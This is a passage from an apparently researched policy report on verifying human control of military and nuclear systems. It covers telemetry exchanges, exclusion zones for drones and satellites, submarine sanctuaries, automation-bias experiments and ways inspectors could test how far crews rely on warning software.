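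The tapes were originally due within 50 days of the test, along with a description of the data format and a profile of the missile's acceleration. The launching side had to identify any gaps in the recording and explain them where possible. The other side could acquire the equipment to play the tapes. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Special Topics* describes Russian-built machines that the US National Security Agency used to process tapes from Russia. The recipient could publish the data only if both sides agreed, according to the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*.

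Each side could also record the other's broadcasts and compare them with the tapes. Like this independent recording, the stored hash in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme makes it harder to alter the official record later. The independent recording is stronger evidence because a rival can intercept a missile's broadcast with its own antennas, while a glass box hashes whatever the owner's console sends it.

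New START, which took effect in 2011, required much less sharing of telemetry. Russia objected to a full exchange because it was developing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones. The United States also had less need for the data, since the new treaty did not limit throw-weight and counted the warheads actually on each missile. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, said the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify the treaty. The two sides kept a small exchange to build confidence.

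According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, each side would provide telemetry from the same number of launches, up to five a year, and would choose which launches to include. Each side could encrypt telemetry from any launch it did not intend to consider for the exchange. The treaty's annex, published by the US Department of Defense, also excluded data from the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads.

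The treaty's joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012), agreed to exchange telemetry from one launch by each side in 2011, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reports the same number for 2012. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, complained that one exchange a year set a bad precedent. It would be a bad precedent for checking drone attacks, because a state that could choose which record to show would not choose one of an unlawful attack. The sampling formula works only if the inspectors choose the records at random.

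Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and refused to meet to agree on further exchanges of telemetry. The United States then announced that it would not provide it unilaterally, as the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) explains. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement, according to AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026).

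Rivals can evidently exchange records of even their most important weapons when both sides gain from it. But START covered peacetime test flights and had no rules on who would order a launch in war. A government willing to reveal how its missile accelerated might still refuse to let a camera film its command post.

### Records near nuclear forces

Gubrud and Altmann consider their measures sufficient for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people or "nonstrategic military targets". They write that strategic weapons may need stronger measures, and nuclear forces are strategic. Nobody has publicly reported testing the scheme near nuclear forces, but it could apply to some activities there.

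Conventional attacks are the easiest case. If a drone hit a missile-warning radar, as Ukrainian drones did at Armavir in 2024, a record could show whether a person had chosen the radar as the target. That might help an attacker who used Jiang's proposed military hotline to explain that a machine had malfunctioned. A hash that the treaty organisation already held would show whether the attacker had since edited the record. Altmann allows months of delay, which would be far too long in a crisis, so the attacker would have to volunteer the record and the organisation would need to download identifiers soon after each attack.

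A drone patrolling near missile launchers may never fire, so its glass box would have to log other data, such as its position and each order to change course. This record could show that an operator had sent the drone towards the launchers, but the stored times might also reveal the pattern of a secret patrol. An undersea vehicle would be even harder to cover, because it may have no link to its console when it acts.

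Launch crews could record exercises in the same way, with dummy codes to protect the real ones. Inspectors would see who passed on the order and whether the crew waited for it. But the owner plans the exercise and can make sure everyone follows the rules that day. Missile test launches are few enough that inspectors could ask for the record of every one. Even so, each record would show only the path the order took during that test, so a second line into the launch equipment might not appear in it.

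A record showing months after a nuclear launch that a machine had fired the missile would come too late to help the people it hit. The prospect of a later investigation might make a government more careful about drone strikes, but it would add little to the fear of nuclear retaliation.

A state can also break a rule against machine launch for decades without firing anything. Perimeter, for example, has never launched a nuclear weapon. If it had a fully automatic mode and the Soviet Union had accepted Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the number of recorded nuclear engagements, $N$, would have stayed at zero, and inspectors would have had no record to request.

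## Monitoring from a distance: exclusion zones, markings and signals

A state can check a rule about where uncrewed vehicles may go without waiting for a weapon to fire. It can often measure the position of another state's vehicle with its own radars, telescopes or underwater microphones, so the owner does not have to open the vehicle or hand over records. Arms controllers call such equipment national technical means when it works without entering the other state's territory.

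As far as the public record shows, no nuclear-armed states have agreed on an exclusion zone for uncrewed vehicles around nuclear forces. Two CNAS studies contain the most specific proposals.

### From "autonomous" to "uncrewed"

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) suggested that governments keep autonomous systems out of some areas, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route, or waters that two countries claim. It offered this as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces mistrust without necessarily limiting weapons. CNAS recognised that governments would find it hardest to agree on zones in the places that most needed them, because staying out of disputed waters might seem to weaken a country's claim.

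A zone closed only to autonomous systems would also be hard to verify, because a remotely controlled drone can have the same hardware as an autonomous one. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired American submarine officer Thomas Shugart, therefore covers both kinds. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, from Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund Shugart's study, gives the same reason for covering both.

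The 2024 study recommends that the United States and China define potential exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems and agree on standard signals and radio frequencies. Each country would have a way to indicate that it had lost control of a vehicle, and would avoid blinding the other's navigation sensors or control links. Neither would put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea vessels. Either side could at any time exempt its vehicles from these measures, except the nuclear ban.

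Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, doubts that the two countries would agree on permanent zones in particular places. He suggests that they define types of area where uncrewed vehicles would operate only unarmed, and that either military could announce such areas during a crisis. Such areas would be easier to accept than permanent zones, but the two sides would have to start monitoring them when they trusted each other least.

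Unlike the other measures, the nuclear ban would be hard to monitor from a distance, because CNAS lists the presence of a nuclear weapon among the things that outsiders cannot readily verify. A neutron detector might help, but someone would have to hold it against the vehicle. The ban in the 2021 study was narrower than the 2024 version, covering only launch platforms that can return, such as an uncrewed bomber, and exempting one-way weapons such as missiles and torpedoes. Poseidon seems to fall under that exemption, although CNAS discussed it as a possible obstacle to the ban. The 2024 wording is broad enough to include a weapon like Poseidon, but it is meant for the United States and China, and Poseidon is Russian.

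### Markings and loss-of-control signals

Many ships and aircraft already broadcast their identity and position by radio, using AIS at sea and ADS-B in the air. A rival can compare these broadcasts with its own sensor data. If radar shows a vessel ten miles from its broadcast position, either the radar or the broadcast is wrong.

An uncrewed vehicle could also signal its degree of autonomy with paint, lights, flags or a radio message, but a rival could not check the signal independently and would have to trust the owner. In 2021 CNAS contrasted such markings with a fighter pilot's habit of tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath, which others can see for themselves. Even an honest owner might mislead, since a vehicle can change modes during a mission, and operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing.

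A signal that a vehicle is out of control could be more useful, because an owner who wants to avoid a war has a reason to send it. Ships already show two red lights, one above the other, when they cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. Shugart wants an equivalent for an uncrewed vehicle that has "gone rogue". But a fault that disables the controls may also disable the transmitter. The owner would then have to give the warning, and might not notice the fault for hours if the vehicle normally kept radio silence.

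A state could also send a drone to photograph a missile launcher and claim that the drone was out of control. CNAS argues that the best rules are self-enforcing, meaning that a state harms itself by breaking them. An agreement could apply this idea by allowing the other side to capture or destroy any vehicle whose owner had declared it out of control. A state that made a false claim would then lose the drone, though it might accept that loss if the drone was cheap and the photograph was good.

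### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Many of these ideas are modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft that met on or over the high seas. For example, crews were not to aim their guns at passing ships. The agreement relied heavily on existing rules for avoiding collisions and on established signals.

According to CNAS, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the American and Soviet navies but did not end them. In the 1980s Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships. Relations between the two countries also improved in the early 1970s, which may explain part of the reduction. The United States and China have had less success with similar agreements from 1998 and 2014, and dangerous encounters between their forces have continued.

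The agreement governed conduct that both crews could see, such as ramming, so violations were easy to verify without inspectors. CNAS thinks rules on visible behaviour could also work for autonomous vehicles.

Existing rules often leave out uncrewed vehicles. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart writes that this would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had had a crew. He also points out that the 2014 US-China agreement defines warships in a way that appears to exclude uncrewed ones. Closing these gaps would at least make violations clear. As CNAS acknowledges, it probably would not have saved the Reaper, because an agreement cannot stop a state that has decided to violate it.

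### The South China Sea exercise

CNAS and Stanford University's Hoover Institution tested the proposed measures in a tabletop exercise, a game in which experts talk through a crisis. CNAS published the results in 2024. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* and Founders Pledge describe the exercise's design. In the scenario, set in 2030, China holds live-fire exercises around the disputed Spratly Islands, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides deploy large numbers of uncrewed vehicles.

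The players included current and former American officials, military officers, academics and staff from AI companies. The organisers divided them into groups with different measures already in force and asked each group how the crisis might develop.

CNAS concluded that the measures might have limited use in a full crisis because one or both sides might set them aside. Uncrewed vehicles give leaders what it calls a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, since shooting down a drone can send a message without killing anyone. Leaders who value that option will be reluctant to keep their drones away from the other side.

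The participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China did not, according to Breaking Defense. Shugart told the magazine that the United States would probably program its vehicles to behave this way anyway, and that predictable behaviour by even one side makes accidents less likely.

An exercise of this kind can expose weak points in a proposal, but it cannot show how likely real leaders are to follow it. Neither account mentions Chinese officials among the players. The half-rung idea is also less convincing near nuclear forces. Losing a drone over a disputed reef costs money, but a drone beside a missile launcher may be about to attack, and the launcher's commander cannot safely wait to find out whether it was sent only as a signal.

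The measures remain proposals. In May 2026, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* still urged the American and Chinese presidents to discuss how to prevent accidents with military AI.

### How much warning a zone gives

To pass Nitze's test, a zone has to give its defender time to respond. If sensors detect a vehicle at the edge, the warning time is the width of the zone divided by the vehicle's speed. For a zone 100 nautical miles wide (185 kilometres), an undersea drone at 5 knots and a jet-powered drone at 400 knots would take

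$$\frac{100}{5}=20\text{ hours},\qquad \frac{100}{400}=0.25\text{ hours}=15\text{ minutes}.$$

A submarine moving at 10 knots could travel 200 nautical miles in 20 hours. Fifteen minutes might be just enough time for the crew of a truck-mounted missile to start driving. The exclusion zone would have to be 8,000 nautical miles wide, more than a third of the way around the Earth, to give 20 hours' warning of the faster drone.

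Both figures are best cases. If the sensors searched the boundary only every six hours, the slow drone could be 30 nautical miles inside before anyone noticed. If the drones carried weapons with a range of 50 nautical miles, they would need to cross only half the zone, and the warning time would fall to 10 hours for the slow drone and 7.5 minutes for the fast one.

### Airspace around bases and launchers

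Radar is the main sensor for detecting aircraft, but the curve of the Earth hides those that fly low. Over flat ground, a radar 20 metres up can detect a drone flying at 50 metres only within about 48 kilometres. At 400 knots, the drone would cover that distance in less than four minutes, so most of the 15-minute warning would be lost. Radars on aircraft, or a chain of radars along the boundary, could restore much of that time. Small, slow drones can look like birds on radar, but cameras, microphones and receivers tuned to control signals can help at short range.

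Most missile fields and bomber bases are well inside their owner's territory, where foreign military aircraft already need permission to fly. An agreed exclusion zone would therefore make the most difference near coasts and borders. Such a zone would have given Russia no warning of the drones that Ukraine launched from trucks near Russian air bases in June 2025. A zone centred on each mobile launcher would reveal the launcher's position, so the boundary would have to enclose the whole region in which the launchers move.

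An intruder's radio broadcasts, painted markings or wreckage may identify its owner, but not conclusively, because manufacturers sell the same model to several countries and wreckage may carry false markings. CNAS notes that companies sometimes operate uncrewed vehicles for a navy, as Saildrone has done for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf. A third country could fly a common type of drone into the zone to start a quarrel between the two parties. If the drone gets away, the defender may have little more than a radar track and perhaps a photograph, which could show missiles under the wings but not a bomb in a closed bay.

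### Orbits near warning satellites

A vehicle in high orbit is much easier to follow. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2021) proposes that China, Russia and the United States keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from each other's high-altitude satellites. The protected satellites would include those that detect missile launches and those that relay orders to nuclear forces. Some are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above a fixed point on the equator, and others are in Molniya orbits, which keep them high over the northern hemisphere for most of each circuit.

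The three states would exchange confidential lists of the satellites they wanted to protect. A satellite moving to a new position could pass through a protected satellite's zone if its owner gave 24 hours' notice and kept it at least 250 kilometres from the protected satellite. An owner could send only one satellite at a time through any one country's zones. The zones would not disrupt existing operations much. Acton and colleagues calculated that in January 2021 the three countries would have had to move only seven geostationary satellites.

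A fuel-efficient approach from the edge of the zone to its centre would take about a day. An attacker could cut this to six hours by using as much fuel as a communications satellite normally needs in a year to hold its position. Acton and colleagues therefore suggest checking nearby satellites every two or three hours. With a three-hour interval, the defender would have at least three hours to move its satellite, even if an attacker crossed the boundary just after a check. A declared satellite using the exception for repositioning could cover the last 250 kilometres in about two hours at the same average speed, so the defender would have to watch it more closely.

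Several kinds of sensor can do this, each with gaps. Ordinary ground-based telescopes don't work through cloud or in daylight, though infrared ones can track geostationary satellites during the day. Radio telescopes can locate a satellite only while it is transmitting. Radar works in all weather but covers a small part of the sky at a time, so it is better for following a known satellite than for searching. Acton and colleagues think the United States could probably already verify the agreement for most of the geostationary orbit, but are less sure about Russia and least sure about China.

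Tracking a satellite from its launch usually shows who owns it, and many satellites are listed in a United Nations register. Disputes are still possible, and the proposal would send them to an annual meeting or, if urgent, to diplomats. It would not cover privately owned satellites, so a government might hire a company to make the approach. Telescopes cannot show whether a satellite that can inspect or repair others is meant to damage them. The zone avoids that problem because every uninvited approach by a government satellite would count as a violation.

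### Do undersea drones threaten missile submarines?

An ocean exclusion zone would be worth the effort only if drones could find or follow submarines. In *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, Laurel Baker (2024) argues that American planners should assume drones will eventually be able to do so. She expects AI to combine data from different sensors and eventually coordinate swarms of cheap drones that a submarine would struggle to detect. She accepts that the drones still need better batteries, propulsion and sonar, and that sending data from deep water in real time is a long way off.

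Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them over the next 20 years. A searcher has to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint sound is a submarine or noise, and keeping false alarms down means missing some quiet submarines. A submarine can also move into water the searcher has already covered. The defender can add decoys and jamming, and maintain sensors and drones near its own coast more easily than a rival can from across an ocean.

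Stefanick makes the stronger case on whether a rival could track an entire fleet, because he explains which physical limits better software would not remove. Laurel Baker relies more on the expectation that drones will keep improving. But Stefanick's conclusion does not rule out some danger to individual submarines. He considers quiet attack submarines or drones that listen for sound perhaps the most important near-term sensor threat in the waters near Russia and China. Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol, so it could lose its whole deterrent at sea if a rival followed that submarine.

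### Submarine sanctuaries

American missile submarines hide in the open ocean. Russian and Chinese ones operate nearer home, in areas called bastions that aircraft, ships and attack submarines defend. A bastion is a sanctuary that its owner enforces by threat. In 1986 the US Navy said publicly that its attack submarines would enter Soviet bastions in a war.

Singer (2017) proposed that countries agree on sanctuaries for their submarines. He was more concerned with knowing whose submarine had fired a missile than with drones. If each country's submarines stayed in its own waters, the victim of an attack could rule out some suspects.

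One version of his plan has three zones. Close to its coast, each country would have waters where only it could collect data that might help locate submarines, and where the other parties would conduct no naval operations. Farther out, it would have a larger patrol area, which other countries' warships could enter if they carried no nuclear weapons and did not trail its missile submarines. Waters free of nuclear weapons would separate different countries' patrol areas. The coastal rule would exclude a rival's surveillance drones, armed or unarmed.

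Lines of hydrophones (underwater microphones) would detect submarines crossing the boundaries. Small electric drones would be harder to hear. If a hydrophone could detect one only within a nautical mile, a circular boundary with a radius of 100 nautical miles would need more than 300 hydrophones. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, could detect even a silent drone. A station fixed to the seabed could use active sonar freely, since its position would not need to be secret.

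Underwater intruders do not broadcast their identity, and a recording of an intruder's sound might reveal at most its type. Retrieving the vehicle is the surest way to learn more. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an underwater drone in the South China Sea, and the United States publicly demanded its return. A state that had sent a drone to follow a missile submarine would be less likely to claim it. Drones that drift quietly between the hydrophones, or that were placed on the seabed before the agreement began, could remain undetected.

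Singer would also put a sealed navigation recorder on each submarine. The recorder would occasionally release enough information to show that the submarine had not entered the nuclear-free waters. A small drone might carry the message away from the submarine before sending it, so that the signal did not reveal the submarine's position. Singer wrote that states would need a thorough study of such technology before they could seriously consider negotiating.

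### Complaining without revealing the submarine

Suppose the agreement instead forbade drones to come within a certain distance of any missile submarine. The submarine's crew would probably be the first to know of a violation, but complaining about it might help the rival more than the drone had, because the complaint could reveal where the submarine was.

A submarine that used active sonar to confirm the drone's presence would risk exposing itself. Stefanick notes that others can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the submarine can detect anything with it. Laurel Baker thinks submarines will almost never be able to hunt drones this way. Reporting the drone to headquarters by radio could also expose the submarine.

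The complaint would then reveal the submarine's approximate position. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, but a complaint that a drone had come within five nautical miles of one would narrow its location at that moment to an area of about 270 square kilometres.

Delaying a complaint would help hide the submarine's position, but only slowly. If the submarine moved at up to 5 knots, a day later it could be anywhere in an area of about 170,000 square kilometres, which is less than 1 per cent of an ocean region of 20 million square kilometres. After a week the area would be almost 8 million square kilometres. A complaint made then would reveal little about the submarine's current position, but it would come far too late to make the drone leave. Repeated complaints would also show where the submarines like to patrol. A rival could send out many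 drones to see which ones drew a protest.

A large fixed zone with its own sensors would avoid most of this. The government could complain that a drone had crossed the boundary without revealing whether a submarine was nearby or had detected it. To keep that secret, it would have to complain about every crossing the fixed sensors detected and never about one that only a submarine had detected. Such a zone would suit a bastion, whose general location is already known. It would do little for American submarines, which rely on hiding in an area of ocean too large for anyone to search or fence off.

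### What a position cannot show

Observers can know where a vehicle is without knowing whether it is armed. They can sometimes see weapons on the outside, but a small undersea drone could carry an explosive charge inside its hull, where another drone would carry a battery.

A vehicle's position also does not show whether a person is steering it. Founders Pledge suggests that this may become clear once a war begins and both sides jam communications, because vehicles without autonomy may stop working properly. Jamming a drone in peacetime to find out would break CNAS's proposed rule against interfering with control links. The result would also be ambiguous, since a drone that kept flying might only be following a route programmed before take-off.

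The purpose of a voyage can be just as unclear. A drone travelling back and forth across the approach to a submarine base might be mapping the seabed for a cable company, recording the sounds of departing submarines, or both. Even a genuine survey of depth, temperature and currents would help a navy predict how sound travels there and decide where to listen for submarines.

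## Checking how much people rely on machine advice

No sensor can measure how a leader reached a decision in the way that radar can measure a drone's distance from a submarine base. A machine may have selected the evidence, ranked the options and set the pace of the decision before the leader gave the order, and inspecting the launch equipment would not show how far the leader relied on the machine.

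The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that states may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that stopping AI from taking control of the weapons does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch, because AI can also change how people make decisions.

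### Three definitions and one warning

A human is "in the loop" when the machine cannot complete an action until a person does something, such as entering a code. A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. "Meaningful human control" usually also requires that the person understand the situation, have time to judge it, be able to change or stop what the machine does, and answer for the result.

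These usages are common, but Su and colleagues found in their study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that governments have not agreed on any of them. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Russia called it inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. Britain said the right amount of involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The United States avoids the word "control" for conventional weapons and refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

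American policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball quotes a national report in which the United States promises a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Russia, in its report for the same conference, says that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role. The American wording usefully covers the information that reaches the president as well as the launch, but an officer who only forwards a program's message would still count as a human in the loop.

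A hypothetical warning shows how a state could nominally meet all three definitions. A program receives 40 sensor reports in two minutes. It discards 36 as noise, including reports from two radars that have detected nothing, and classifies an attack as probable based on the other four. It then ranks three responses, with immediate launch at the top, and starts a six-minute countdown.

A duty officer has to press a key before the warning goes to the leader, so a human is in the loop. The program also sends mobile launchers out of their garrisons unless a general stops it, which puts the general on the loop. The leader has had training, sees a summary of the evidence, can choose any option or none, and is legally responsible for the choice. A government lawyer could reasonably call this meaningful human control.

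Yet all three people have seen only what the program selected. None of them knows about the two radars, so none has an independent reason to doubt the warning. If each had separate evidence and would miss one false alarm in ten, all three would miss the same false alarm once in a thousand times ($0.1^3$). But because they all judge the same four reports, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that all three miss a false alarm could be close to one in ten. A telephone line to the radar stations would probably add more safety than a fourth official.

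Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the same change in military work generally. AI takes over sensing, targeting and parts of judgement without replacing the person at the end of the process.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In a warning centre, automation bias could cause a war over a false alarm, and algorithm aversion could lead officers to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

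Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested both errors on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians were no older than 25 and had attended university.

Each participant looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, using the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they called it extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

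On the five easier pictures, participants could check the advice against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals include trials with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

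Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44 per cent of trials, about the same as the civilians. This probably overstates the cadets' distrust. The total of 516 trials is almost exactly what 236 cadets would produce if every easier picture with AI advice counted, including those where correct advice matched the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept their answer in those cases were not rejecting the advice. The study acknowledges that it cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

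The adviser's reputation affected the cadets more than whether it was human. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. A nuclear warning program would almost certainly be described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines of varying accuracy. Officers might therefore be least ready to doubt a warning system that had worked well for 20 years.

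A larger experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found the opposite problem. It gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, a co-author, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study.

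The two results are compatible because the Israeli team measured willingness to approve a strike, while the West Point test measured whether people noticed a mistake. Neither experiment involved a nuclear warning, in which the stakes are higher and the officer may have no picture to check. The Australian Army Research Centre concluded from its own simulations that people sometimes ignore an AI system's data entirely. Inspectors could not assume from these findings that a particular crew trusts its machine too much or too little, so they would have to test that crew.

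### Procedures, staffing and decision times

Written procedures are the easiest evidence for a host to provide. A manual might require an officer to consult a second sensor before forwarding a warning, and the host could show that page with the technical details blacked out. The page would prove only what the officer is supposed to do. A bad manual would be stronger evidence than a good one, because an instruction to accept every warning above a certain confidence score would show heavy reliance. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that an army can order its staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the organisation is at fault, not the operator.

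Inspectors can learn more about practice from staff lists and decision times, but these are easy to misread. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, which a reader quotes on Schneier on Security, refers to reports that Israeli operators approved targets from a system named Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong to blame hasty operators, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. To settle this, an inspector would have needed to see the commanders' rules as well as the decision times.

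Sometimes nobody has time to deliberate, with or without a machine. During the war of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody could follow a rule requiring several minutes of human thought in such a case, and an honest report of the time available would show this.

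A foreign inspector could plausibly see how many people work in a warning centre and what training they need. Actual decision times are much more sensitive, because a rival could learn from them how quickly an attack has to arrive to prevent a response.

### A second source of information

Inspectors could look for evidence that does not pass through the program. Mittelsteadt's proposed method for tracing commands to a weapon would also work for tracing information to a person. In the invented case, inspectors would start at the leader's screen and work back. They would find that every line came through the program and could conclude that the leader had no independent basis for judgement at that post.

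A host could permit some of these checks without revealing what its sensors detect. It could show that a telephone connects the command post to a radar station and let inspectors hear somebody answer. It could also switch off the program during a drill and have the staff assess invented sensor reports by hand. If they couldn't do it, the inspectors would know that the staff depended on the program, regardless of what was written in the manual.

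This is probably the most useful evidence a foreign inspector could realistically obtain, because it concerns equipment and can be checked on the spot. But a leader with four minutes to decide may never pick up the telephone, and the radar operator who answers may be looking at a screen that the same software has already filtered.

An explanation written by the program would not count as a second source. In the Israeli experiment, explanations made people less averse to the machine's advice and, according to the abstract, more thoughtful about it. But an explanation would not have helped the leader in the invented case if it had covered the program's four reports and left out the two radars.

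### Exercises with planted errors

An exercise can show how a crew responds to a wrong recommendation. The organisers would feed invented sensor data into a copy of the warning system and make the program report an attack that the data did not support. They would then watch to see whether anyone noticed.

The exercise would also have to include attacks that the crew should report, since a crew that rejected every warning would otherwise get a perfect score. Kahn and colleagues describe a crew that wrongly overruled its machine. They say the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected this and shot the airliner down.

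Inspectors could measure reliance more directly by borrowing the random assignment used at West Point. Suppose 20 crews receive the same ambiguous data. Ten of them, chosen at random, also see a program assessment that an attack is likely, and the other ten see one that it is unlikely. If nine crews in the first group report an attack and only one in the second does, most of the crews are following the program. If both groups report an attack about equally often, the crews are judging the data for themselves.

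A reassuring result takes many trials. A crew that accepted one false alarm in ten would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 29 independent tests in a row:

$$0.9^{29}\approx 0.047.$$

Inspectors would need 29 tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the crew's error rate was below one in ten. To show that it was below one in a hundred, they would need 299. Cadets can classify ten aircraft in a few minutes, but a command exercise may take hours. Crews who have met several planted errors will also start to expect them.

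The host can also choose its best crew and coach it. Inspectors could reduce this problem by picking the crew at random from the staff list on the morning of the test. This would hardly work for the leader, whose decision matters most and who may refuse to be examined by a rival.

Secrecy would limit the exercise even more. A rival who learned which warnings a crew rejects could try to make a real attack trigger similar ones. A foreign inspector might therefore be allowed to watch an exercise with invented data at a training centre and learn whether the result was "pass" or "fail", but would probably not see the detailed scores. No state is publicly known to have opened such an exercise to a rival.

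Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

### Interviews

Interviews might reveal practices that the manual leaves out. An inspector could ask when an officer last overruled the program, what happened afterwards, and whom the officer would call to check a warning. The answers would be fairly convincing if several officers, interviewed separately, gave the same details. But the host would probably have someone in the room, and an officer who admitted to approving warnings without reading them would risk their career.

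General questions about trust would be less useful. Kahn and colleagues found that neither participants' stated attitudes to AI nor their knowledge and experience of it reliably predicted who would follow wrong advice. An officer who sincerely said "I never trust the computer" might still do what it recommended.

### National audits and reports to other states

A state's own auditors could see almost everything the state would hide from foreigners, including real decision times, exercise scores and the leader's briefing screen. The United States conducted a "fail-safe" review of its nuclear forces in 2022, and Su and colleagues suggest that future reviews cover AI model failures and threats to information security. They also want nuclear-armed states that already cooperate to develop a common way to assess the risks of AI.

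Other SIPRI proposals would give the auditors criteria to apply. States would discuss human control separately for each nuclear function and identify which features of AI they find destabilising. Each would then set national standards for safety, testing and regular review, with stricter rules for riskier uses, as in the European Union's AI Act. SIPRI also suggests a mechanism for shutting down an AI system, training for decision-makers, and national declarations on how states use AI in their nuclear forces. The UN Security Council might endorse such declarations.

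A common standard for each function would help verification most. An auditor can check a requirement that "the duty officer must have two sources that do not share software", but not a declaration that "humans remain in control". Su and colleagues warn that a commitment to human control may offer no meaningful safeguard without working definitions, technical benchmarks and a way to hold people accountable.

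The Arms Control Association's proposals call for more disclosure. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on which AI tools they use in nuclear operations and what they do to reduce the risks, with independent audits of their practices. In his speech, he proposes that nuclear-armed states report to a standing group of government experts, which would also discuss further limits. He would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and forbid AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets, whether in advance or during a war.

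Physical disconnection is the easiest of these rules to inspect, but it would not have helped the leader in the invented case, whose program was never connected to the missiles. The ban on target selection addresses the ranking of options more directly, but it is harder to check, because a planner could use an ordinary office computer to ask an AI model for a list of targets and then type the answer into the official plan.

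Kimball does not say who would appoint the auditors or what they could see. National auditors would have access but little credibility abroad, and foreign ones would have the reverse problem. As a compromise, a rival state might help write the test scenarios, while national auditors run them and report only the agreed result. The rival would still have to trust the auditors' honesty.

Reports would be most useful if they made specific claims that other evidence could contradict. According to Kimball's speech, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. That statement shows that the command relies on AI, but not whether any of it reaches a warning officer. A report might list the tools that do, the number of staff who can work without them, and how often crews rejected a planted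 error. The host could falsify all three, but a false number is riskier to publish than a vague promise because a defector or a later inspection might expose it.

Researchers are also trying to turn the general principle into specific measures. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to develop policy options for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations. The partners plan to assess the options for American forces, partly through tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other countries' forces whether the options would work there. *Firebreaks* reports no results. The last step will matter for verification, because a measure that suits American procedures may have no equivalent in a country that keeps its procedures secret.

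### Testing the model itself

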